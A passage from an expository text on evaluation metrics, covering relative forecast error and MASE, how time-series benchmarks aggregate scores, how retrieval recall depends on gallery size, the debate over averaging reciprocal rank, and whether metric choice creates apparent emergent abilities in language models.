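| No-change reference | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.304 |

XGBoost combines many decision trees. Fable 5.1, the best of the language models, reduced the error by 12.2% on average despite having no training on the tasks.

That reduction was 10.5% on the ordinary tasks and 13.6% on the policy tasks. The difference may only mean that "no response" is an easier forecast to beat than "same as last time", so it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 predicts responses to policy better than ordinary behaviour. Comparing models is safer, because on any one task their errors are divided by the same reference error. The small model Qwen3.5-4B has a RelMAE of 1.14 on the ordinary tasks and 1.43 on the policy tasks, so it falls further behind Fable 5.1 on policy, whereas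 an easier reference would have lowered both models' figures.

A prediction of no response can also be hard to beat. One task asks what share of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household answers 5%, while three leading models predict 30% to 40%. For a household that answers 5%, predicting no response is off by 5 points and predicting 30% is off by 25, five times as much. Huang and colleagues also calculate the ratio with signed errors in the numerator, which reveals such overestimates, while a correlation could miss them entirely.

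The probability tasks use a different error measure but show the same difficulty, and no model beats the no-change reference on them. In the ordinary probability tasks, 26.9% of answers exactly repeat the household's previous answer, so the reference has zero error on those.

### Scaled errors

Ratios fail when the reference is exactly right, because the denominator is zero. HouseholdBench avoids this by adding up the errors before dividing, but older forecasting studies often took a ratio for each observation. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed that many popular metrics gave infinite or undefined values on ordinary data, such as monthly sales of a lubricant that some months did not sell at all. Their alternative, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), takes its denominator from the past instead of the test period:

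$$\mathrm{MASE}=\frac{\dfrac1H\displaystyle\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

The history runs up to time $T$ and the forecast covers the next $H$ steps. In the original version $m=1$, so the denominator is the average change from one step to the next. Current benchmarks usually set $m$ to the length of a season, such as 12 for monthly data, so the denominator compares each value with the one a season earlier. The denominator can still approach zero if the history barely changes. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) checked that this does not happen in the 100 forecasting tasks of *fev-bench*.

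A model can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast. MASE divides the model's error by the naive forecast's error one step or one season ahead in past data, but the model may have to forecast much further ahead. If a series is a random walk, the naive forecast's typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so its scaled error 16 steps ahead is about 4. The series can also be more volatile in the forecast period than in the past. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season, scores between 1.1 and 3.9 on a version of MASE across eight groups of short-horizon tasks.

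Dividing a model's error by that of a naive forecast can greatly change how its results compare across datasets. *EIDOS* (2026) reports the MASE of the pretrained forecasting model Chronos-2 on two sets of data-centre measurements taken every five minutes. At a medium horizon, it is 4.36 on the first set and 0.96 on the second, which makes the model look more than four times as bad on the first. *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) divides the model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast and reports ratios of 0.959 and 0.777, so Chronos-2 beats the naive forecast by 4% and 22%. Its MASE is higher on the first set mostly because that set is harder to forecast from its own history.

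Dividing by the naive forecast's score changes the order of models much less. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* compares the rankings before and after this step and finds an average Kendall's τ of about 0.9, so roughly 95% of model pairs keep their order.

### How time-series benchmarks combine errors

Most current benchmarks for time-series models take this second ratio and then average it over tasks. If $E_{rj}$ is the error of model $j$ on task $r$ and $E_{r\beta}$ is that of the reference, the summary over $R$ tasks is the geometric mean

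$$A_j=\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)^{1/R},\qquad S_j=1-A_j .$$

The second form, $S_j$, is called a skill score, and researchers use related scores to combine quite different kinds of task.

| Benchmark | Point-forecast error | Reference | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, 97 tasks | MASE | seasonal naive | $A_j$, lower is better |
| TIME, 98 tasks | MASE | seasonal naive | $A_j$, lower is better |
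| fev-bench, 100 tasks | MASE | seasonal naive | $S_j$, higher is better |
| WhatIf-Bench | WAPE | last value | $S_j$, higher is better |

WAPE, the metric in *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), is the total absolute error divided by the total size of the true values. It depends on where the measurement scale puts zero, so an average error of 1 degree is 10% of a mean temperature of 10 °C but 0.35% of the same temperature in kelvin. If the model and the reference share the same total, dividing the model's WAPE by the reference's cancels that total and leaves the relative MAE.

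The geometric mean also makes the ranking independent of the reference. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 4 on two tasks and model B has errors of 2 on both.

| Reference's errors | Arithmetic mean of ratios, A | Arithmetic mean of ratios, B | Geometric mean, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.13 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

With the arithmetic mean, A ranks first with one reference and B ranks first with the other. With the geometric mean, they tie both times, because changing the reference multiplies every model's result by the same factor. HouseholdBench uses arithmetic means, so the order of models with close scores, such as Claude Opus 5 at 0.905 and GPT-5.6 sol at 0.910, could depend on the reference. Sampling error alone makes that order uncertain.

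A drawback of this independence is that cutting an error from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting one from 2 to 1, even if nobody would notice the first improvement. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme task can't dominate. A company that wants to minimise the total cost of its errors would still do better to weight each task by how much its errors cost. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) uses a geometric mean of ratios for GIFT-Eval and an average weighted by dataset size for a collection of over 100,000 series from forecasting competitions.

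The choice of tasks is also a form of weighting. GIFT-Eval has 55 datasets, and 21 of them appear at three horizons each, so they supply 63 of its 97 tasks. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) accounts for this in its uncertainty estimates by resampling whole datasets instead of single tasks. Shchur and colleagues avoid repeating a dataset at several horizons.

Skill scores and relative errors can make equal improvements look different. *TimeRSI* (2026) reports that MASE skill improved from 37.8% to 40.6% on fev-bench and relative MASE improved from 0.640 to 0.630 on TIME. The skill scores correspond to 62.2% and 59.4% of the reference's error, so the error fell by 4.5% on fev-bench and 1.5% on TIME.

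The reference doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect the size of every score. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 has a MASE skill of 35.5%, so its error is typically 64.5% of the seasonal naive forecast's. Hourly electricity demand follows a daily cycle, so repeating the last hour's value all day is a much worse forecast than repeating yesterday's pattern. The same model would therefore have a higher skill if the last-value forecast were the reference. The seasonal naive forecast ignores trends, which makes it a weaker reference for series that have them. *$t_0$* (2026) finds that every model it compares on TIME has a lower relative error on strongly trending series than on the rest, and the weaker reference probably explains part of that difference.

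## What does a retrieval score depend on, and may it be averaged?

A retrieval score has no unit, but like a relative forecasting error, it depends on something outside the model, in this case the gallery of items being searched. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which a correct item ranks above every wrong item in the gallery. Adding wrong items can lower that share but never raise it, so a recall@1 of 60% means little without the size of the gallery.

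### Recall and gallery size

For a query with one correct item among $N$, the chance level of $k/N$ falls as the gallery grows. The score of a good model falls too. Suppose each wrong item has the same probability $q$ of outranking the correct one, independently of the others. A single wrong item stays below the correct one with probability $1-q$, and all $N-1$ of them must do so, which gives

$$\mathrm{Recall@}1=(1-q)^{N-1}.$$

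Exact-match scores on long answers have the same form, since every part has to be right. The following values are an illustration, not measurements:

| $q$ | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A model with $q=0.001$ gets 99.9% of one-to-one comparisons right, but in a gallery of 1,000 it ranks the correct item first for only 37% of queries. The benefit of a better model also depends on gallery size. Cutting $q$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises recall@1 by 0.08 in the smallest gallery, by more than 0.5 in the middle one and by 0.37 in the largest.

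The cutoff $k$ also has a large effect. With $q=0.001$ and 1,000 items, about one wrong item outranks the correct one on average. Recall@1 is 0.37, but recall@5 is above 0.99 because five or more wrong items rarely outrank the correct one.

### Measurements on large galleries

Real scores fall much more slowly than the formula predicts. *Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) compares the formula with results on ILIAS, a benchmark with 1,232 queries that each ask for images of one particular object. Its gallery can include up to 100 million distractors, which are images that match no query. With a single $q$ for all queries, the predicted score collapses to zero as the gallery grows, while the measured score drops by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase.

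Recall@1 declines slowly as the gallery grows because queries differ in difficulty. With the backbone DINOv3-L, a correct image outranks all 100 million distractors for 55% of queries, while other queries fail in small galleries. Suppose that a fifth of queries have $q=10^{-2}$, a fifth $10^{-3}$, and so on down to $10^{-6}$. Recall@1 is then 65% with 1,000 items, 45% with 10,000 and 25% with 100,000. Each tenfold increase in gallery size makes about one more group fail. If every query had the average of these five values, Recall@1 would be 11% with 1,000 items and practically zero with 10,000.

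Meivar and Avidan report that the difficulties of real queries spread over about six powers of ten, though somewhat less evenly than in this example. They also found that assuming distractors act independently changed the predictions by a few percent at most.

Face recognition follows a similar pattern. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews measurements by Vareto and colleagues on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people. The share of correct first matches fell by a roughly constant amount each time the gallery doubled in size. A larger gallery is more likely to contain a strong lookalike.

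For five pretrained backbones on ILIAS, the scores below are mean average precision, which rises as correct images move up the list:

| Backbone | 5 million random distractors | 5 million hard distractors | 100 million distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | 0.374 | 0.311 | 0.266 |
| PE-core-L | 0.355 | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| SigLIP2-L | 0.341 | 0.253 | 0.213 |
| SigLIP-L | 0.324 | 0.242 | 0.200 |
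| DINOv2-L | 0.230 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

The backbones rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. DINOv3-L leads PE-core-L by 0.019 with 5 million random distractors and by 0.043 with 100 million. No single correction factor would convert one column into another, because when the gallery grows from 5 million to 100 million, DINOv3-L keeps 71% of its score and SigLIP-L keeps 62%.

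Meivar and Avidan instead estimate the conversion separately for each query. They take a random sample of distractors, find the share that outranks each correct image, and multiply it by the size of the full gallery to estimate how many would outrank the image there. If fewer than five sampled distractors outrank it, the count is too unreliable, so they fit a curve to the highest similarity scores in the sample and extend it, much as engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records.

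From a 5% sample, this method predicted the scores at 100 million with an average error of 0.005. This is enough to separate most of the backbones, but not PE-core-L and SigLIP2-L, which are 0.010 apart. Small samples work much less well. For DINOv3-L, the error was 0.005 with 50,000 distractors and 0.09 with 10,000. The sample also has to be random and come from the same source as the full gallery, so the method cannot convert a score on holiday photographs into one on X-rays.

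### What the gallery contains

Two galleries of the same size can give quite different scores. ILIAS selected the hard distractors in the table for their difficulty, and they lower PE-core-L's score by 0.084 compared with the same number of random ones.

The gallery can also reveal information about the answers. *Beyond Full-Context Accuracy* studies EEG-to-image retrieval, in which a system identifies the picture a person saw from a recording of their brain activity. The standard test has 200 recordings and 200 pictures, one for each recording. A system that matches all the recordings at once can therefore rule out pictures it has already matched to other recordings.

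*Beyond Full-Context Accuracy* (2026) added to the gallery 1,800 pictures that match no recording. Recall@1 fell for every method, and methods that match recordings jointly lost much of their advantage over those that treat each recording separately. Strict one-to-one matching had benefited strongly from the original gallery, and some of its lead there came from the rule that every picture has a matching recording, which would not hold in most applications.

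A system can also limit the gallery it searches. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of stored memories for AI agents that serve several people, recall@5 for an unrestricted search fell from 0.974 to 0.616 as memories about other people accumulated. Two designs that searched only the memories each user was entitled to see stayed at 0.974. Their score does not depend on the total number of stored memories, because the search excludes the extra ones.

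### Scores that use the position

Recall@k ignores where an item ranks within the first $k$ results. Other ranking metrics give more credit for higher positions. The reciprocal rank is the simplest. If the first correct item for a query is at rank $r$, then

$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac1r .$$

The mean over queries is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR.

Average precision takes account of all the correct items. If a query has $R$ of them, at ranks $r_1<\dots<r_R$, the share of correct items among the first $r_j$ results is $j/r_j$, and

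$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{j}{r_j}.$$

Mean average precision, the score in the ILIAS table, is the mean of average precision over queries. Benchmarks often count only correct items ranked within some cutoff, which is 1,000 for ILIAS.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, also allows for degrees of relevance. Each item at rank $i$ has a gain $g_i$, such as 1 for a relevant item and 0 for an irrelevant one, and the metric discounts gains further down the list:

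$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ best\ possible\ order}}.$$

Moffat calculates these scores for every possible ordering of five items, two of them relevant. Four of the ten orderings are enough to show how the metrics differ:

| Ranks of the two relevant items | RR | AP | nDCG | Share relevant in first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
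| 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 5 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.250 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.501 | 0.250 |

Reciprocal rank depends only on the first relevant item, so the first two orderings tie. The first three metrics rank "1 and 5" above "2 and 3", while the share of relevant items in the first four results gives the opposite order. In a gallery this small, even the worst possible ordering, shown in the last row, has an nDCG of 0.50.

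With only one correct item, average precision equals reciprocal rank. The metrics still disagree about how much it is worth to move that item up by one place:

| Improvement | Gain in RR | Gain in nDCG | Gain in recall@1 | Gain in recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rank 2 to rank 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1 | 0 |
| rank 3 to rank 2 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| rank 11 to rank 10 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0 | 1 |
| rank 100 to rank 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |

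### The case against averaging

Information retrieval researchers have long disagreed about these unequal steps. In *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, Fuhr (2018) objects that reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 between ranks 1 and 2, and by another 0.5 between rank 2 and finding nothing. He concludes that the scores only put results in order. Under Stevens's rules, a mean requires an interval scale, so on this view the mean reciprocal rank has no clear meaning.

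Suppose system A finds the correct items for two queries at ranks 1 and 10, and system B finds both at rank 2. A has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.55 compared with 0.50), but B has the better mean rank (2 compared with 5.5). If reciprocal rank only establishes an order, there is no reason to prefer mean reciprocal rank to mean rank.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr extended the objection to other popular metrics, including average precision and nDCG, in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*. Their remedy is to replace the scores with evenly spaced ones:

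1. Choose a length for the result list, such as the first three items.
2. Write down every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant items in a list of that length.
3. Calculate the metric for each pattern and sort the different values that occur.
4. Replace these values, in order, with evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

A list of three items has eight possible patterns of relevant and irrelevant items. If a query has at least three relevant items, the nDCG values for these patterns are 0, 0.235, 0.296, 0.469, 0.531, 0.704, 0.765 and 1, and the new scores are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. A list with one relevant item, in first place, has an nDCG of 0.469, and a list with relevant items in second and third place has 0.531. The new scores increase the gap between these two lists from 0.06 to 0.14 and reduce the gap between the best two lists from 0.235 to 0.14.

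Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr found that spacing the scores evenly substantially affected the order of systems' average scores. It also changed, on average, about a quarter of the decisions about whether two systems differ significantly. This shows that the spacing matters, but not that even spacing is better.

They also point out that the number of relevant items differs between queries, so the possible values of a normalized metric differ too. A query with one relevant item can have an average precision of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but not 0.7, which is possible for a query with two. This difficulty would remain even if the possible scores for one query were evenly spaced.

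### The replies

Moffat answers that the values on an interval scale can be unevenly spaced, as long as equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. For example, the salary gaps between successive ranks of professor may be $50, $100 and $150. The ranks alone only have an order, but nobody objects to averaging the salaries.

A metric can likewise assign a value to each kind of search result. Moffat imagines a search company whose users would pay 1 cent for a list with the first relevant item at rank 1, half a cent for rank 2, a third of a cent for rank 3 and so on. These prices in cents are the reciprocal ranks, so their average over queries is the company's expected income per query. If users' valuations follow this pattern, moving the first relevant item from rank 1 to rank 2 loses as much value as going from rank 2 to a list with no relevant items.

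Moffat also argues that even spacing has implausible consequences. For reciprocal rank, it means scoring each list by the rank of the first relevant item. Moving that item from rank 100 to 99 would then help a searcher as much as moving it from rank 2 to 1.

His other example is rank-biased precision, a metric that he helped to design and that Fuhr and colleagues accept as an interval scale. In one version, a relevant item adds 1/2 at rank 1, 1/4 at rank 2, 1/8 at rank 3 and so on. If a query has only one relevant item, the score is 0.5 when that item is at rank 1, 0.25 when it is at rank 2 and 0 when it isn't retrieved. These scores are half the reciprocal ranks that Fuhr objects to. The example is a strong reply to the claim that this pattern of scores by itself disqualifies a metric, but it doesn't establish that either metric matches what searchers want.

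Tetsuya Sakai, another retrieval researcher, had already questioned the claim that reciprocal rank can never match users' perceptions. According to Moffat, Sakai pointed to an experiment in which people saw two pages of results side by side and chose the more relevant one, so their choices could be compared with the scores from different metrics. Such experiments can identify metrics that put pages in the wrong order, but they reveal less about how large the gaps between scores should be, and an average depends on those gaps. To study the gaps, an experimenter could ask people whether they would rather have the correct item at rank 1 in one search and rank 10 in another, or at rank 2 in both.

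The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. In *Response to Moffat's Comment* (2022), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr accept that user satisfaction is the ultimate goal and that metrics should reflect the user's viewpoint. They also deny that they meant to disparage past research. In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023), Moffat still requires the numbers to reflect users' experience, and he does not defend averaging arbitrary scores.

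### What an average assumes about usefulness

For queries with one correct item, a short calculation shows exactly where the two sides differ. Let $s(r)$ be the score for finding the item at rank $r$, and suppose that it never rises with $r$ and eventually reaches or approaches zero. The mean score is then

$$\bar s=\sum_{k\ge1}\bigl[s(k)-s(k+1)\bigr]\,\mathrm{Recall@}k .$$

This works because an item at rank $r$ counts towards recall@k for every $k\ge r$, and the steps in $s$ from rank $r$ onwards add up to $s(r)$. Every such average is therefore a weighted sum of recall scores, with these steps as the weights.

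Reciprocal rank gives recall@k a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$, which is 1/2 for recall@1, 1/6 for recall@2 and 1/12 for recall@3. Evenly spaced scores over the first ten results give recall@1 to recall@10 a weight of 1/10 each. In the earlier example, even spacing gives system A a mean of 0.55 and system B a mean of 0.90, the reverse of their order under reciprocal rank.

The evenly spaced average measures usefulness only if every place gained within the first ten is worth the same to the searcher. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr derive this spacing from the list of possible results, not from evidence about searchers, and it changes with the length of that list. Reciprocal rank measures usefulness only if half of the possible benefit comes from having the correct item first. That is plausible for someone who wants one quick answer, but much less so for a patent examiner who will read the first hundred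 results anyway.

Both averages also assume that usefulness adds up across queries, so an excellent result for one search can make up for a failure in another. Average precision and nDCG make a further assumption by dividing by the best possible result for the query. Moffat points out that this makes a relevant item worth more when relevant items are scarce, although the searcher usually can't know how many there are.

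Recall@k avoids part of the dispute because each query scores either 0 or 1, so the mean is the share of queries that score 1, whatever one thinks about intervals. Choosing k still involves an assumption about which ranks are useful. If software identifies a landmark from only the closest photograph, a correct match at rank 2 is as useless as one at rank 2,000, and recall@1 counts exactly the cases that work. If a person looks through ten photographs and picks one, recall@10 is more relevant.

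In some comparisons, none of these choices affects the winner. If one backbone's recall@k is at least as high as another's for every $k$, on the same queries and gallery, then by the formula its mean is at least as high under any metric that never gives a lower position a higher score. Systems A and B don't meet this condition, because A has the higher recall@1 (50% to 0%) and B has the higher recall@2 (100% to 50%). Plotting recall against $k$ for two backbones would show such a crossing, but a single average does not.

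## Can the choice of metric create an apparent jump in ability?

Recall@1 is an all-or-nothing score for each query. Such a score can stay near zero while a model steadily improves, then climb quickly. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether this explains abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large language models.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. In LaMDA, another family of language models, the rise came at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters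 did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

Wei and colleagues also considered whether the metric caused the apparent jumps. On six tasks, small models assigned higher probability to the right answers as model size increased, even while their scores stayed near chance. But scores also rose suddenly on multiple-choice tasks and under metrics that give partial credit, so Wei and colleagues judged the metric to be at best an incomplete explanation.

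Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a smooth improvement can look sudden because of how researchers score it. The models involved are long out of date, but the argument applies to any family of networks.

### Exact match on long answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the right one. In many model families, the loss falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters $N$. With constants $c>0$ and $\alpha<0$, this gives

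$$-\log p=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad p=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

Exact match gives a point only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

$$\text{exact match}\approx p^{L},\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens}=L(1-p).$$

For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Chance of getting a token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
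|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 removes two wrong tokens and adds 11 points of exact match, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes 1.8 wrong tokens and adds 70 points.

Researchers usually plot scores against model size on a logarithmic axis. Under the power law, a longer answer moves the curve on such a plot to the right without making it steeper. Exact match is $\exp[-L(N/c)^{\alpha}]$, so a model needs $L^{1/|\alpha|}$ times as many parameters to match its one-token score on an answer of $L$ tokens. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same factor for answers with several fields. If a tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss, a model must be ten times as large to get the same score on an answer twice as long. Even the smallest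 model tested may already be well up the curve when answers are short, while most of the models may be on the flat part near zero when answers are long.

### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. They use it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. But the assumption can greatly change the estimated exact match. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and 60% of tokens right on the other half. Its average is 80%, as in the first row of the table, but its exact match is 50%, not the 1% calculated by assuming independence.

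*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors build up by having models keep a running total, adding one number per turn. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. The models became less accurate as the conversation grew longer, and less accurate still when it contained their own earlier mistakes. Models that reason before answering did not lose accuracy because of their earlier mistakes.

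*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) avoids assuming independence by defining $q$ as the chance of success at a step when all earlier steps were right. If $q$ is the same at every step, the chance of getting all $r$ steps right is exactly $q^r$. The average accuracy per step can be lower than $q$ because it includes steps taken after a mistake. In that case, raising the average to the power $r$ underestimates how often the model completes the task.

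### The size of the test set

A small test can hide low scores completely. On a test of $n$ items, accuracy can only be a multiple of $1/n$. The model with a token accuracy of 0.80 has an exact match of 0.0115, so it answers about one question in 87 correctly. The probability that it gets none right on a test of 50 questions is

$$(1-0.0115)^{50}\approx0.56 .$$

It would score zero more often than not, and so appear to lack the ability. A tester would need about 260 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the model got only 70% of tokens right, the tester would need about 3,750. One of the tasks that Wei and colleagues classed as emergent has only 32 questions, which they say may add noise.

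Sampling many answers to each question also makes low success rates measurable. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) used this method and found that small models improve consistently in ways ordinary tests miss, although some of the gains accelerated faster than a standard scaling law allows. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues had models of eight sizes answer 128 school mathematics problems repeatedly. They fit smooth curves to the success rates over about five orders of magnitude of training compute, but predictions for the largest model were reliable only when based on models within about two orders of magnitude of its compute.

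Most segmentation and depth heads give the same output every time for the same image, so repeated sampling helps little. Measuring their rare successes requires more images or a metric that gives credit for near misses.

### Arithmetic in the GPT-3 family

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted exact matches, performance on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to correct an answer, performance improved gradually. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula $p^L$ predicts.

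Both metrics scored the same outputs, so the difference between the curves must come from the scoring. The evidence that the underlying progress was smooth is weaker, because only four model sizes were available. The largest model had 175 billion parameters and the next largest had 6.7 billion, so the experiment could not detect a sudden change between those sizes.

A smooth metric can also be a poor measure of arithmetic. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 2000, the answer 1999 has an edit distance of 4 and the answer 9000 has an edit distance of 1.

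### Which metrics show jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models with reported emergent abilities, so they analysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. To look for jumps, they used an existing emergence score. For models in order of size with results $y_1,y_2,\dots$, it is

$$\frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}},$$

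with a plus sign if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Results of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60 have a score of 60, while five evenly spaced results from 0 to 0.60 have a score of 4.

At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible jumps. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei labelled by hand, over 92% of cases used either exact match or multiple-choice grade. Both metrics are popular ways to score language tasks, so the 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use them.

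A more direct test was to change the metric on the same task. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. The Brier score measures how far the probabilities are from the right answer. With two options, it can be written as $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the right one:

| Probability of the right option | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score (lower is better) |
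|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |

Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and scored them with the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. This result also answers part of the objection from Wei and colleagues, because a multiple-choice score can jump even though the answer has only one part.

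Metrics that give partial credit can change abruptly too. BLEU, for example, compares runs of one to four words with a reference text and takes a geometric mean of the match rates, so it is zero if no run of four words matches. In simulations, a small increase in the error rate per token made BLEU fall steeply.

Removing a jump does not necessarily make progress predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that multiple-choice scores also depend on the probability the model gives to each wrong option, which can fluctuate as models grow. Using the Brier score did not solve this problem.

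### Jumps induced in vision networks

The vision experiments in the 2023 paper bear most directly on tables that mix different tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden abilities in vision models, so they set out to produce some by changing the metric. They trained three families of small networks:

| Images | Networks | Ordinary score | Score that jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | autoencoders with one hidden layer | mean squared error | share of images with an error below a cutoff |
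| Omniglot, handwritten characters | transformers that read sequences of images | accuracy per image | share of sequences with every image right |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet convolutional networks | accuracy per digit | share of groups with every digit right |

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The networks in this family differed in the length of that list, and their mean error fell smoothly as it grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then defined a new score, the share of the $n$ test images $x_i$ whose reconstruction $\hat x_i$ has a squared error below a cutoff $c$:

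$$\mathrm{Reconstruction}_c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\!\left[\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2<c\right].$$

With cutoffs of 0.003 and 0.004, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Not every cutoff has this effect.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case as the probability that a continuous score passes a threshold. How sharply that probability rises depends on how similar the test items are. Suppose the mean error falls from 0.005 to 0.003 and the cutoff is 0.004. If every image's error is within 0.0005 of the mean, the share below the cutoff rises from 0% to 100%. If the errors are spread evenly between zero and twice the mean, it rises only from 40% to 67%. In retrieval, mixed query difficulty similarly makes recall rise more gradually.

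For Omniglot, convolutional layers turned each character into features, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, read a sequence of these features with their class labels. Accuracy on single characters improved steadily as the transformer got larger. Accuracy appeared to jump when Schaeffer and colleagues gave a point only if the network classified every character in a sequence correctly. They describe sequences of one to five characters and plot the jump for three. If errors were independent, a network with 60% accuracy per character would get all three right 22% of the time.

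The MNIST networks also improved steadily on single digits, but their scores jumped when all $K$ digits in a group had to be right. The text describes groups of up to five, but the plotted curves are for six, eight and ten. With ten digits, an accuracy of 70% on each digit gives a group score of 3%, 90% gives 35% and 99% gives 90%. Independence is a much safer assumption here than for tokens, because the network classifies each digit separately.

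These experiments show that a metric alone can make smooth progress look sudden. Because Schaeffer and colleagues chose the metrics to produce this effect, the experiments do not measure how often it has happened in published results.

Some real vision benchmarks also use all-correct scoring. Winoground presents two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The usual score gives a point only if the model rates each image as more similar to its own caption than to the other one, and each caption as more similar to its own image, so four comparisons must be correct. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, instead gave a point when the correct pairing had the higher total similarity. The score of SigLIP-B16, a model that compares images with text, rose from 10.25% to 67%. Chance also rose, from 1/6 to 1/2, so much of the gain comes from an easier test.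 Changing the metric moved the model from below chance to above it, but it would be misleading to say that the model had gained an ability.

### What the 2023 paper did not claim

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities of language models may appear abruptly, while others only seem to because of the metric. In the preprint of May 2023 they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", but they softened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the conference version. Popular accounts were closer to the earlier wording. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

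They also note that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that human judgments might themselves have thresholds. A bank account number with one wrong digit is as useless as one with five. For someone who needs a 20-digit number copied correctly, the rise in exact match from 12% to 82% is a real jump in usefulness, even though accuracy per digit only rose from 90% to 99%.

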